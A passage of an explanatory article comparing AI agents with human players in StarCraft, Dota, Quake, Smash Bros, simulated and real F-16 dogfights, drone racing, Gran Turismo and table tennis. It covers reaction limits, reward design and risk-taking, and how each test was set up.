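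Besides having to use the camera, the losing version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that had beaten Komincz. The extra training mattered, since the versions that beat Komincz had won 94% of their practice games against the less-trained versions that played Wünsch. Komincz also had experience from five earlier games, and he exploited AlphaStar's poor handling of its units when he harassed it. One game is not enough to establish why AlphaStar lost. Korzekwa thought the camera and the short training were the most likely causes, but couldn't rule out that every version had the same weakness.

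### Grandmaster rank under tighter limits

In October 2019, DeepMind published results for a version with stricter limits, which it had set in consultation with professionals. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, describe three main changes:

- The program could take at most 22 different actions in any five seconds, less than half the earlier limit of 50, although the two counts may not be exactly comparable.
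- It had to use a camera. In a separate comparison, Vinyals and colleagues found that the camera did lower performance.
- It could play all three races instead of only Protoss.

This version took about 110 milliseconds to process what it saw and act. It also had to decide in advance when to look at the game again, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to notice something unexpected.

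The program played anonymously on the game's European servers. It reached Grandmaster level with all three races and ranked above 99.8% of about 90,000 players. Wünsch, who had joined the project and co-authored the study, said its control was excellent but no longer felt superhuman. A program could beat almost everyone without the January version's bursts of speed.

The results do not show that AlphaStar could beat the best professionals. Its highest rating was 6,275, with Protoss, while Wünsch's was about 6,334. By the game publisher's formula, a player 59 points behind should win about 46% of games. The January version had beaten Wünsch 5–0, but he was not playing his usual race. The two versions also differed in too many ways to attribute the change in results to speed alone, and we can't tell from the rating whether massed Stalkers would still beat Immortals under the new limits.

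Vinyals and colleagues tested the effect of speed separately by comparing agents trained under different speed limits, using one map, one race and less training. Agents with much lower limits played worse, as expected, but so did agents with higher limits. They suggest that the faster agents may have spent more of their training refining unit control and less of it learning varied strategies. If so, a machine's speed can keep it from finding good strategies that don't depend on speed. After the first matches, Irpan had wondered whether tighter limits might force AlphaStar to learn something new.

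### OpenAI Five's reactions

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five. Each player controls one character, called a hero, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the enemy's base. OpenAI's program, OpenAI Five, used five copies of the same network, one for each hero.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains how the program's reaction delay worked. The game runs at 30 frames per second, but the program observed only every fourth frame, and its response to one observation did not take effect until the next. It therefore reacted to an event after 167 to 267 milliseconds, or 217 on average. People take about 250 milliseconds to react to a visual signal in laboratory tests, and probably longer during a match. The delay was partly meant to save computing power.

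Even with the delay, OpenAI Five reacted more reliably than people do. A person has to notice an event, and may be looking at another part of the map. OpenAI Five received all the visible information at every observation, and its delay was the same however busy the game was. Irpan describes a match in which a human player chose the hero Axe, planning to jump next to opponents and force them to attack him. This plan works against people because they can't reliably react in time, but OpenAI Five disabled Axe as soon as he arrived, every time.

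In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota world champions, OG, 2–0. According to OpenAI (2019), both OpenAI Five and AlphaStar had beaten professionals in private but lost their live professional matches. OpenAI then let the public play against OpenAI Five for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of these wins, the human team had abandoned the game, sometimes before the fighting began. Excluding those games, the program won 99.0%. The games used only 17 of Dota's 117 heroes and left out a few items.

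### Spending, sacrifice and aggression in Dota

Berner and colleagues write that OpenAI Five seemed to judge very precisely when an attack was worth the risk of losing a hero that was low on health, a situation in which people are often cautious. They add that it spent resources and used powerful abilities with long recharge times more readily than people, who tend to save both in case a better opportunity comes along. In the match against OG, the program also paid to revive dead heroes early in the game, which Player.One noted is unusual in human tournaments.

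Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, explained the early payments by saying that AI generally favours short-term gains. The training settings partly support him. By the end of training, a reward 14 minutes in the future counted about 37% as much as an immediate one, in a game that typically lasts 45 minutes. But 14 minutes is still much longer than a fight, which lasts a few seconds.

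OpenAI rewarded the program for gathering resources and other progress as well as for winning, because it learned poorly from wins alone. Berner and colleagues think these extra rewards probably influenced how it played, so its early spending is weak evidence that people save too much. People could copy that spending, since it requires no special reflexes, but attacking with a badly injured hero may depend on calculating damage exactly and escaping in time.

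OpenAI Five took fewer risks as it improved. Early in training it sought large group fights, which led either to wins in under 20 minutes or to long losses. In August 2018 it beat Team Secret, a professional team, in 17 minutes, then lost to them in 49 and 39 minutes. Later versions avoided fights when they were behind and gathered resources instead. This fits the theory that a team with plenty of time left should usually prefer a strategy with good average results to a gamble, even when it is losing.

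OpenAI Five also estimated its probability of winning, but the estimate had little effect on its aggression. OpenAI added the estimate in June 2018 to inspect the network. Unlike Watson, OpenAI Five did not choose its actions by comparing win probabilities. The estimate also barely influenced the training of the rest of the network, which learned from the mixture of rewards.

The estimate did determine which heroes the program picked before a game. OpenAI calculated it for all 4,900,896 possible pairs of teams, and the program chose the hero that gave it the highest estimate if the opponents made their best replies. In the first game against OG, the estimate rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after OG's first choice.

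### Slowing a trained agent, or training a slow one

Researchers can limit a program after it has learned to play, or train it under the limit from the start. DeepMind did both with agents for a version of the shooting game Quake III Arena in which two teams try to capture each other's flags. Players can also shoot opponents to "tag" them, which sends them back to their base.

*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) reports that the agents reacted to a newly visible opponent in 258 milliseconds, compared with 559 for people. The agents hit with 80% of their shots, and people with 48%. People were better at long range, where they made 17% of their tags, compared with 0.5% for the agents.

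The researchers then reduced the agents' accuracy to about the human level without retraining them. The agents won less often than before, but still more often than people. This is good evidence that the agents didn't depend on superior aim, because they had no chance to learn a style better suited to their lower accuracy.

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) tested the effect of reaction time in *Capture the Flag* by training agents with a 267-millisecond delay. Strong human players won only 21% of games against these agents, and intermediate players won 12%. The delayed agents tagged opponents about as often as people did but picked up and captured more flags. Their advantage therefore seems to have come from movement and teamwork rather than shooting.

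Professional game testers who looked for weaknesses won 30% of their games against the delayed agents. Testers had won 25% against the earlier agents after 12 hours of practice, so the delay doesn't seem to have helped the testers much. In a separate test, two professional testers beat the agents after six hours of practice on an advanced map, according to PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*.

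Delay had a much larger effect in the fighting game Super Smash Bros. Melee. In *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee*, Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017) trained an agent that reacted within 33 milliseconds. It outscored all ten ranked professionals in their results, with 65 knockouts to their 36. In *At Human Speed*, Firoiu and other colleagues held each action in a queue before it took effect. They trained agents against the game's built-in opponent for a day, with delays of up to 250 milliseconds. Agents with longer delays learned more slowly and played worse.

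This result was partly due to the training method, so it doesn't prove that good play in the game requires superhuman reactions. A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the action takes effect. By then its character may be stunned or in the air. People seem to deal with their own delays by anticipating the near future, so the researchers added a network that predicts the game up to the moment when the action takes effect.

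They tested the agents against a professional ranked 41st in the world.

| Delay | Predicts ahead? | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 milliseconds | No | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 milliseconds | Yes | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 milliseconds | Yes | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The sample is small, and an agent that wins a third of its games on average would still lose six in a row about 9% of the time. But a predicting agent also clearly outscored the others when the researchers trained agents against each other with the same delay. So when a delayed agent plays badly, its strategy may depend on fast reactions, or its designers may not have found a good way to train it under the delay. In the other fighting game, an agent beat professionals 11–1 with a delay of 230 milliseconds, so human-like reactions were clearly fast enough for an aggressive style.

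The delayed Smash agents still had the advantage of being able to change their action 30 times a second, or 1,800 times a minute, while top StarCraft professionals rarely exceed 400 actions a minute.

A more informative experiment would train a full-strength system from scratch at several speeds and compare its results and the strategies it learned. This was too expensive in 2019. Berner and colleagues wrote that even four variants of a full training run would have cost too much, and AlphaStar's training used 32 specialised processors for each of 12 agents over 44 days. The Generals.io agent of 2026 beat the best human players after seven days of training on four graphics processors. Generals.io is a much simpler game, but its agent needed so little computing that researchers could repeat the training at many speeds.

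## Air combat in the simulator and in flight

Air combat, like StarCraft, rewards fast and exact control. A StarCraft program that takes a bad risk loses only simulated units, but air combat researchers wanted to move their programs from the simulator into real fighter aircraft, where a tactic that wins in simulation could kill someone.

### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether programs could learn to dogfight (fight another aircraft at close range). DeMay, White and colleagues, whose laboratory at Johns Hopkins University ran the contest, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022). Eight teams wrote programs that flew simulated F-16s one against one, using only guns. After practice rounds that began in November 2019, the teams met in a three-day final in August 2020.

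On the last day, the four best programs competed in a knockout tournament, with 20 fights per round from starting positions that favoured neither side. Heron Systems, a small company from Maryland, beat Aurora 17–2 and then Lockheed Martin 16–4. Its program then fought an Air Force F-16 pilot, call sign Banger, who had graduated from the Weapons Instructor Course, roughly the Air Force's version of the Navy's Top Gun school. The program won all five fights without taking a hit.

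Banger had watched the earlier rounds and tried to evade the program's head-on attacks. He lost the first four fights quickly. In the fifth he turned hard away from the program and lasted longer, but still lost.

Lockheed Martin's program also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, according to Pope and colleagues. It fired head-on and from the side, and exploited the pilot's mistakes. A program could therefore beat an expert in this simulator without being as aggressive as Heron's.

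### Why the head-on attack paid

The simulator had no bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a cone 2° wide in front of its nose, so the nose had to point within 1° of the target. At a distance of d feet, the damage per second was

(3000 − d)/2500

which is zero at 3,000 feet and one unit per second at 500 feet.

Suppose two aircraft fly straight at each other and the distance between them shrinks by v feet per second. An aircraft that stays on target from 3,000 feet to 500 feet does a total of

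(1/v) · ∫ (3000 − d)/2500 dd = 1250/v

units of damage. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, the pass through the zone takes two seconds and does one full unit. Pope and colleagues do not say how many units of damage an aircraft could take. But most fights in the final ended in the first head-on exchange, so one good pass was usually enough.

The attacker does most of its damage at the end of the pass. If it turns away at b feet, it has done ((3000 − b)/2500)² of the damage available. The table shows this for a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second. The last column assumes that the aircraft are on a collision course and that only the attacker turns, instantly reaching 9 g (nine times the force of gravity), which is as hard as Banger's sharpest turns.

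| Distance at which the attacker turns away | Share of possible damage done | Time left before the aircraft meet | Furthest the attacker can move aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 feet | 16% | 1.6 seconds | 370 feet |
| 1,000 feet | 64% | 0.8 seconds | 93 feet |
| 800 feet | 77% | 0.64 seconds | 59 feet |
| 500 feet | 100% | 0.4 seconds | 23 feet |

An aircraft that keeps shooting until it is 500 feet from its opponent, the closest range at which the gun does damage, has almost no room left to avoid a collision. This fits the reports that Heron's program sometimes passed within 100 feet. The program gained nothing from flying that close, so the near misses were a side effect of aiming for so long.

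The opponent has the same gun and the same two seconds, so a head-on pass is even between equally good shots, but a small difference in aim is enough to decide it. If one aircraft is on target for 90% of the pass and the other for 85%, with the misses spread evenly, the better shot wins with about 6% of its health left, provided the pass lasts long enough for a kill. In the final, Heron's program often won with little health remaining, and a narrow win counted as much as an easy one.

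An aircraft that keeps its nose within 1° of a target 3,000 feet away points no more than 52 feet to one side of it. At 500 feet, the limit is 9 feet. Ben Bell, the Heron engineer, told Sandboxx News that his program won many of its fights with Lockheed Martin's because the Lockheed aircraft's nose was off by that one degree.

### What pilots learn to avoid

Human pilots have reasons besides poor aim to avoid this attack. Aviation Week's article on the trials, *DARPA*, notes that the simulator did not enforce the training rules against close passes and head-on attacks. Dan Javorsek, who ran the contest for DARPA, said both aircraft routinely broke these rules, so Banger did not follow them strictly. But Banger argued that pilots form habits by following them in training.

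Human pilots therefore avoid the head-on attack partly out of habit, and they may also be unable to aim well enough to carry it out. Any fighter pilot can fly straight at an opponent, but keeping the nose within 1° of the opponent for two seconds is much harder. A pilot who aims less well than the opponent is right to avoid a head-on exchange. To separate the effects of habit and aim, researchers would need to test pilots who had practised in the simulator without the training rules until the habit faded.

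The rules also exist for good reason. Colonel James Valpiani, then head of the Air Force Test Pilot School, cited dozens of mid-air collisions involving F-16s and F/A-18s over the last few decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

### How rewards made the programs bold or careful

Bell said Heron's program gave equal weight to damaging its opponent and protecting itself, and that it would take a 51% chance of a kill as it flew into the first pass. Whether that is reckless depends on what a lost aircraft costs. Suppose a kill is worth 1, losing the aircraft costs k, and turning away is worth nothing. If p is the chance of a kill and the program otherwise loses its own aircraft, attacking is worthwhile when

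p − (1 − p)·k > 0, or p > k/(1 + k)

With equal weights, k is 1 and the threshold is 50%. If losing the aircraft and its pilot is ten times as bad as missing the kill, the threshold is 91%. For a drone worth a fifth of its target, it is 17%. A program with a 51% threshold would therefore attack too often in the crewed jet and not often enough in the drone. The drone case is realistic, since the defence writer Peter Singer told the Center for Public Integrity that AI aircraft could be useful as sacrifices that draw enemy fire away from human pilots.

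Bell said engineers could adjust the program to protect itself more. Its odds were usually much better than 51% anyway, since it shot down other programs 213 times and lost 16 times.

Lockheed Martin's engineers trained two networks within one program to approach risk differently. The networks, called the aggressive shooter and the conservative shooter, were trained with almost the same rewards. The conservative shooter earned a constant reward for having its opponent in its sights at nearly any distance within the gun's range, while the aggressive shooter's basic reward doubled as the distance shrank from 2,900 to 1,000 feet.

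The aggressive shooter learned to take the most damaging shots, even when this exposed it to a counterattack. The conservative shooter tended to stay where it could keep scoring, even if each hit did less damage. It also did more to evade long-range fire, because its penalty for being in the opponent's sights did not shrink with distance.

Neither style was best against every opponent. Pope and colleagues tested the shooters against complete versions of their program. Against the most aggressive versions, the conservative shooter won an average of 28 fights in 100 and the aggressive one won 19. Against the most defensive versions, each won an average of 22. These averages cover only two or three opponents each, so the differences may not hold against others. In the contest, a separate network chose ten times a second between the shooters and a network trained to get behind the opponent.

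The designers also made the program cautious by accident. In the final, it tended to break off its attack inside 800 feet to get a better position for the next exchange, while Heron's program kept attacking. It recorded 7% more hits than Heron's program, but from further away, so they did less damage. When it survived the first exchange, it generally gained the advantage.

Pope and colleagues suspect that the program was planning for a longer fight. They had given aircraft ten times the normal health while training the shooters, so that fights would last long enough to learn from. They also left the opponent's remaining health out of the program's inputs, so the program could not detect when it was close to winning.

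Their reward formulas suggest another cause. As the aircraft closed in, the reward for a hit fell to half strength at 1,000 feet and about 2% at 800 feet, although the simulator's gun still did 88% of its maximum damage at 800 feet. The penalty for being in the opponent's sights stayed almost at full strength until about 500 feet. Inside 800 feet, the program could therefore earn little reward but still incur a large penalty, so turning away made sense. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards based on expert knowledge often encourage unintended behaviour.

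Pope and colleagues argue that their program would make a more trustworthy wingman in situations where head-on attacks are too dangerous. They have an interest in saying so, but the program's ability to win from a good position supports their claim.

### What the simulator left out

DeMay and colleagues call the programs' perfect information about their opponents unrealistic. An attack that depends on aiming within one degree is very sensitive to errors in that information. If a sensor placed the opponent 20 feet to one side of its true position, a program aiming at that spot would miss at every distance below about 1,150 feet and lose 45% of the damage available in the pass. A fixed error does the most harm to the most precise player, as with the driver who leaves only a small gap to the wall.

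The gun was unrealistic too. Aviation Week reports that, because of the cone, the teams didn't have to teach their programs when to fire. A real pilot also has to allow for the time bullets take to reach the target.

The organisers tried to offset the handicap of Banger's virtual-reality headset with displays that pointed towards an unseen opponent and flashed red when he was under fire. The simulator also gave him an advantage, because he could make repeated 9 g turns that would have exhausted him in a real cockpit. Five fights are too few to show how often the program would beat other pilots, or even the same pilot after more practice.

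DARPA officials pointed out some of these limits on the day. One called the result "a giant leap", but they described the contest as a simple one-on-one fight in the style of the Second World War, far from what pilots would need before trusting AI in combat (Breaking Defense, 2020).

Bell told pilots who disliked the tactic that something can frighten a pilot and still be effective. That is true, and people may well avoid some good tactics out of fear. But the trials left out the collisions and debris that pilots are afraid of, so they could not show that this was one of those tactics.

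### The X-62A

DARPA continued the work in its Air Combat Evolution programme, which moved AI control into a real aircraft, the X-62A. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft and take commands from a program. Shield AI, which bought Heron in 2021, was one of several companies that took part.

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* (2024) describes 21 test flights over the next nine months, during which engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily. In September 2023 the aircraft fought mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. The team began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finished with nose-to-nose encounters.

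The two aircraft came no closer than 2,000 feet, at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were 1.1 seconds apart. Under AlphaDogfight's scoring rule, an aircraft that broke off at 2,000 feet would have done only 16% of the damage available, so these flights did not test the attack that won the contest.

The Air Force reported that the agents violated none of the training rules that the simulator had left out. Software limits called safety trips kept the aircraft within its permitted speeds and manoeuvres and away from the ground and other aircraft. Safety pilots on board could also switch off the AI, but according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), they never had to during the dogfights.

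Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme, told reporters that the results of the live dogfights were classified. He said the AI had consistently beaten human pilots in simulation, but that those simulations had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added such limits before the live dogfights, so some of the simulated wins may have depended on manoeuvres that would damage a real aircraft.

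In May 2024 the secretary of the Air Force, Frank Kendall, rode in the X-62A while the AI flew it at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The flight was more a public show of confidence than a test of tactics.

Chinese military researchers have reported a real dogfight between two small drones, one flown by AI and the other by a person on the ground. The AI won in about 90 seconds, according to Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight*. At one point the human pilot dived, hoping the AI would follow and crash. The AI instead waited for the other drone to pull up, which worked better than a bold chase would have. But this was only one fight, and the human pilot, being on the ground, couldn't feel the aircraft move.

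### Live sensors and standard fighters

As late as 2025, the X-62A's programs did not have to find their opponents themselves. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists real sensors, enemy interference and opponents who don't cooperate with the test among the things still missing from the aircraft's flights. New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* explains that engineers often feed simulated sensor data to a test aircraft to study one problem at a time.

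In April 2026 the X-62A used a real sensor for the first time in such a test. It carried an infrared pod that tracked the heat of a T-38 training jet and passed the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept the jet. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The company built both the pod and the agent, and it didn't report in this statement how many attempts failed or how accurately the agent flew.

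These flights removed perfect information, one of AlphaDogfight's main simplifications. But an intercept needs much less precise aim than a gun attack, so the flights do not show that an agent could keep its aircraft's nose within 1° of an opponent using real sensor data. The next upgrade will give the X-62A a radar, more sensors and more computing power.

The Air Force is also moving beyond its one special test aircraft. In July 2026 an AI agent flew a standard F-16 fitted with a kit that lets the pilot switch between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the kit controls the aircraft and its sensors without changing the jet's core software. The agency plans to use F-16s with this kit to test several agents at once in fights beyond visual range, where uncertainty about the enemy's position will matter more and close-range gunnery less.

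### How an agent gets permission to fly

Valpiani said in 2024 that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify machine learning for systems that an aircraft needs to fly safely. Test teams have therefore relied on other safeguards to stop an agent that makes a mistake.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of a test flight in which a neural network controls one of two aircraft in formation. The team plans every scenario in advance, tries it in simulation and flies only in good visibility. Separate software monitors for collision risk and can take over from the network, as can a safety pilot. The X-62A's own safety trips provide further protection.

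The modified F-16s went through similar steps. DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) describes simulations starting in 2024 and months of ground tests. Pilots flew the aircraft in June 2026 to check that the new equipment was safe, and the first AI flights followed in July, with a pilot monitoring the agent.

Abrupt safety systems can get in the way of an agent whose advantage is exact control near a limit. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a smoother method on the X-62A in September 2024. Their software, Guardrails, constantly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began an escape manoeuvre, such as a level 180° turn. It then measures h, the smallest safety margin along that predicted path, and mixes the pilot's command with the escape command:

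command = (1 − λ) · pilot + λ · escape, where λ = e^(−βh)

Here β is a constant that sets how early the software intervenes. With an illustrative β of 0.5 and margins in seconds, the escape command has a weight of 5% when the margin is six seconds, 50% at 1.4 seconds and 100% at zero. The pilot, human or AI, can therefore fly close to a limit, and the software gradually takes over only when the pilot is about to cross it.

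Singletary and colleagues report that Guardrails enforced limits on altitude, position and g-force in all 14 tests in which a human pilot deliberately tried to break them. However, the measured g-force briefly exceeded its limit by a fraction of a g because the aircraft took a moment to respond. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified aircraft flying without wind, so real flights need some extra margin.

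Guardrails can supervise an AI pilot in the same way, but these flights did not test that. None of the limits concerned another aircraft, and a fixed altitude floor is easier to protect than the space around an opponent who may turn in any direction. In separate flights in April 2026, the Test Pilot School tested improved safety rules meant to stop autonomous aircraft from breaking limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026). The announcement gives no results.

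## Drone races, driving and table tennis

A collision in the X-62A's mock dogfights could have killed people, and the two aircraft stayed at least 2,000 feet apart. A crash in a drone race usually means only a lost race and some broken parts, so researchers can let a program fly a drone at its physical limits against real opponents.

### Swift

Drone racing pilots steer a small four-rotor drone through a course of gates, wearing headsets that show video from its camera. Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023), in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, raced their program, Swift, against three human champions. The indoor lap was 75 metres long with seven gates, and the first to finish three laps won. Both sides flew drones of the same weight, shape and power, and the human pilots had a week to practise.

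Swift won five of nine races against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. If Swift and the pilots were evenly matched, Swift would still win at least 15 of the 25 races about 21% of the time, so the wins alone are weak evidence that it was better. The lap times are stronger evidence, because Swift's laps were faster on average and more consistent, and its best race was half a second faster than any pilot's.

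Swift responds to its sensors in 40 milliseconds, compared with an average of 220 for expert pilots, and it took off about 120 milliseconds before them. That head start is only about a quarter of the half second. Swift also gained time in tight turns such as the split-S, a half-loop down through two gates. The pilots were faster at the start and end of this manoeuvre, but Swift turned more tightly and was faster overall.

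It is unclear how much of this people could copy. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that pilots plan only about one gate ahead and are used to keeping that gate in view, whereas Swift turned to face it later and relied on other cues in the meantime. Pilots could perhaps unlearn the habit, but one of Swift's cues came from a sensor that measures the drone's acceleration, which a pilot on the ground can't feel.

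Swift lost ten races. It collided with its opponent in four, hit a gate in four, and was slower in the other two.

Flying close to a gate saves time only if the program can locate the drone accurately. In simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues compared Swift with three other methods, including one that followed the fastest possible route, calculated in advance. With perfect position data and simplified physics, every method finished, and the calculated route gave the best lap time. When the researchers made either the physics or the position data realistic, none of the other three completed a lap. Swift still finished, though slightly more slowly, because its training included errors that the team had measured in about 50 seconds of real flight. It had learned how large its errors were, so it could leave small margins, like the driver passing a wall.

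### Racing without watching the opponent

Swift's inputs describe its own motion, the next gate and its last command, but not the other drone. In training it received a reward for progress towards the next gate and a fixed penalty for a crash, which also ended the run. It therefore flies for the fastest expected time in every situation. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that it may risk too much when it is leading and too little when it is behind, while a human pilot with a clear lead can slow down to avoid a crash. The human pilots' lap times varied more than Swift's, which fits this explanation, though ordinary mistakes would also make them vary.

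Flight records from another racing drone, built at the Dutch university TU Delft, suggest how much this could matter. In *MonoRace*, Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) trained six networks to fly it, some faster and some more reliable. M17, whose best time for the course was about 17 seconds, finished 5 of its 7 flights (71%), while M23, with a best time of about 23 seconds, finished 88% of 43 flights.

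M23 is the better choice if the opponent has already crashed and the drone only needs to finish. But if the opponent is certain to finish in 20 seconds, M23 cannot win, while M17 still wins 71% of the time. A program that ignores its opponent flies the same way in both cases, whereas Watson's bets changed with the score. The exact difference in reliability between the two is uncertain, because M17 made few flights and the team later fixed the sensor problem that caused its two crashes.

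### Abu Dhabi

Swift's researchers controlled the track where it raced and used a motion-capture system there to collect training data. In April 2025 TU Delft entered a competition in Abu Dhabi where the organisers supplied the drones, built the course and banned outside help with positioning. Its drone won the main time trial for autonomous drones and then, according to TU Delft, beat three former champions of the Drone Champions League in a knockout tournament.

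The drone won its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59. The official results list no time for its human opponent in either heat, presumably because neither pilot finished. They also list no times for the final, but Robin Ferede of the TU Delft team says in a European Space Agency account (ESA, 2025) that the drone crossed the line first. A pilot who faces a faster drone has good reason to take more risks, so the drone's speed may have contributed to its opponents' failures.

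Human pilots won three heats against other AI drones by finishing the course, with times between 20.74 and 24.07 seconds. The AI drones have no recorded time in those heats.

The TU Delft team, not the program, decided how much risk to take in each heat. It used M17 in the quarter-final and then switched to the faster M16. Ferede said the team adjusted the network between runs in the final tournament because it knew it had to improve against a world champion. An impact could have shifted the camera, so after a crash or repair the team first flew one of its safer networks and used the images from that flight to recalibrate the camera.

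All six networks had the same crash penalty in training. M23 trained with smaller gates and larger random changes to the simulated drone than M16 did, and both differences encourage a network to leave more room.

Simulation predicted the networks' speed well, but not their crashes. Each network finished about 90% of its simulated runs, but the simulator did not accurately reproduce errors in the camera-based position estimates. Aggressive flying also led to several crashes, because the drone's accelerometer reached its limit in the hardest turns and gave false readings. The team then programmed the drone to replace those readings with predictions from a model of its motion. M17 finished all three flights with this correction, compared with two of four without it.

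In January 2026, South Korean pilot Minchan Kim won the second championship's human-versus-AI final, beating the drone of TII Racing, a team from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by five heats to four. The drone had set the event's fastest autonomous lap, 12.03 seconds, according to DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones*.

Dajani (2026) writes in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* that Kim often let the drone take an early lead in the opening heats and flew clean, controlled lines until the drone made a mistake. In the deciding heat he pushed harder from the start, and the drone clipped a gate and could not recover. The two accounts differ on who was ahead at that point. Kim changed how much risk he took during the series, but Dajani does not say how many of his wins came from the drone's crashes.

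Aaesha Al Shehhi, a researcher on the TII team, said the main difference was that Kim had fallen and recovered, which the AI could not do. In the races against Swift, human pilots could also carry on after a crash if their drone still flew. A program that cannot recover therefore loses more from a crash than a person does, so it should leave more room than an equally accurate human pilot.

Other drones are also a hazard. TU Delft's 2025 drone could not detect them and flew into one during a four-drone race. The team won the main multi-drone race in 2026, but in one four-drone race at that event, two drones clipped gates, a third spun off course and only one finished.

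### Gran Turismo Sophy

Gran Turismo Sophy, a program from Sony AI, raced only in a realistic PlayStation driving game. Its crashes could not hurt anyone, but it lost time when it crashed, and stewards penalised drivers for unfair contact. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes two matches between four copies of the program and a team of four leading Japanese players. The program lost the first 86–70 in July 2021 and won the rematch 104–52 in October.

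The racing program GT Sophy was faster than the best players when driving alone on the track. It normally reacted in less than 30 milliseconds, but versions retrained with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds also set superhuman lap times. In most of the hardest corners on one track, GT Sophy braked earlier than the champion Igor Fraga but took the corner faster.

People may be able to copy some of GT Sophy's driving. Valerio Gallo raced against a "ghost" that showed the program's route around one track. He finished in 114.466 seconds, behind GT Sophy's 114.249, but later improved his time to 114.181. More practice might have produced the same improvement, but Fraga said drivers had not used GT Sophy's line through corners before "because we never realized it".

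Racing against other cars was harder to teach. When the designers rewarded the program only for progress around the track, it learned to follow a fast car instead of risking a crash by passing it, so they added a reward for gaining ground on nearby cars. They also had to penalise collisions, but the rules on blame are vague. When they tried to assign blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers found the program much too aggressive, so they penalised it for every collision, regardless of fault. On the fastest track, however, simply raising this penalty made the program very timid.

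The designers kept the general penalty and added others for contact that was probably the program's fault. The penalty for running into the back of another car was proportional to the square of the speed difference. On the fastest track, the program also lost reward if it ran into or sideswiped a car on a straight. The same penalty applied to collisions in bends unless the other car had hit the program's car from behind.

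Two penalties can work better than one. Suppose a pass is worth 1 and the program can attempt it carefully or recklessly. The chance of contact is 4% either way, but the program causes contact in 0.5% of careful attempts and 3.5% of reckless ones. With a single penalty of C for any contact, the average penalty is 0.04C for both, so both are worthwhile if C is below 25 and neither is if C is above 25. If the program instead loses 10 for any contact and another 25 for contact it causes, the average penalty is 0.525 for a careful pass and 1.275 for a reckless one, so only the careful pass is worthwhile.

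GT Sophy's practice opponents also affected how aggressively it drove. A person may brake for a difficult corner a fraction of a second earlier than GT Sophy would, and a program that has practised only against copies of itself may hit that person's car from behind. Practice against only the game's slower built-in drivers made GT Sophy too aggressive, while practice against an aggressive opponent made it less competitive. The designers used a mixture of opponents.

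GT Sophy still received two penalties for excessive contact in the last race of the rematch, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings. Wurman and colleagues also enlarged the network and improved its training between the matches, so the collision penalties do not fully explain the change in results.

Unlike Swift, GT Sophy received detailed information about nearby cars, but its rewards did not depend on its finishing position. It tried to pass on a straight at the first opportunity, even when this left the opponent enough room to pass it back. It also tried to pass drivers who would soon have to slow down to serve a penalty, when a person might have waited for an easy pass. This may be because its training gave less weight to later rewards. A reward ten seconds away counted about 35% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 30 seconds away about 4%.

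### Ace

Sony AI's next machine, Ace, is a robot arm that plays table tennis against people. Its early opponents wore helmets, pads and glasses until it had passed safety checks, according to Sony AI's *Inside Project Ace* (2026).

Sony AI (2026) reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, a level below professional. It lost to both professionals it faced, Minami Ando and Kakeru Sone, and won only one game in those two matches, according to Gizmodo. In December it beat one professional and lost to another.

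It then played eight more professionals between February and April 2026 and beat seven of them at least once. The table uses results from Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026). All matches were best of three games. Sony AI says they all followed official rules, but the first five sessions were internal assessments without external umpires.

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Date in 2026 | Matches Ace won | External umpires |
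|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 17 February | 100% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 26 February | 75% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 4 March | 0% | No |
| Shiomi | 32 (women) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 18 March | 100% | No |
| Kihara | 13 (women) | 25 March | 100% | Yes |
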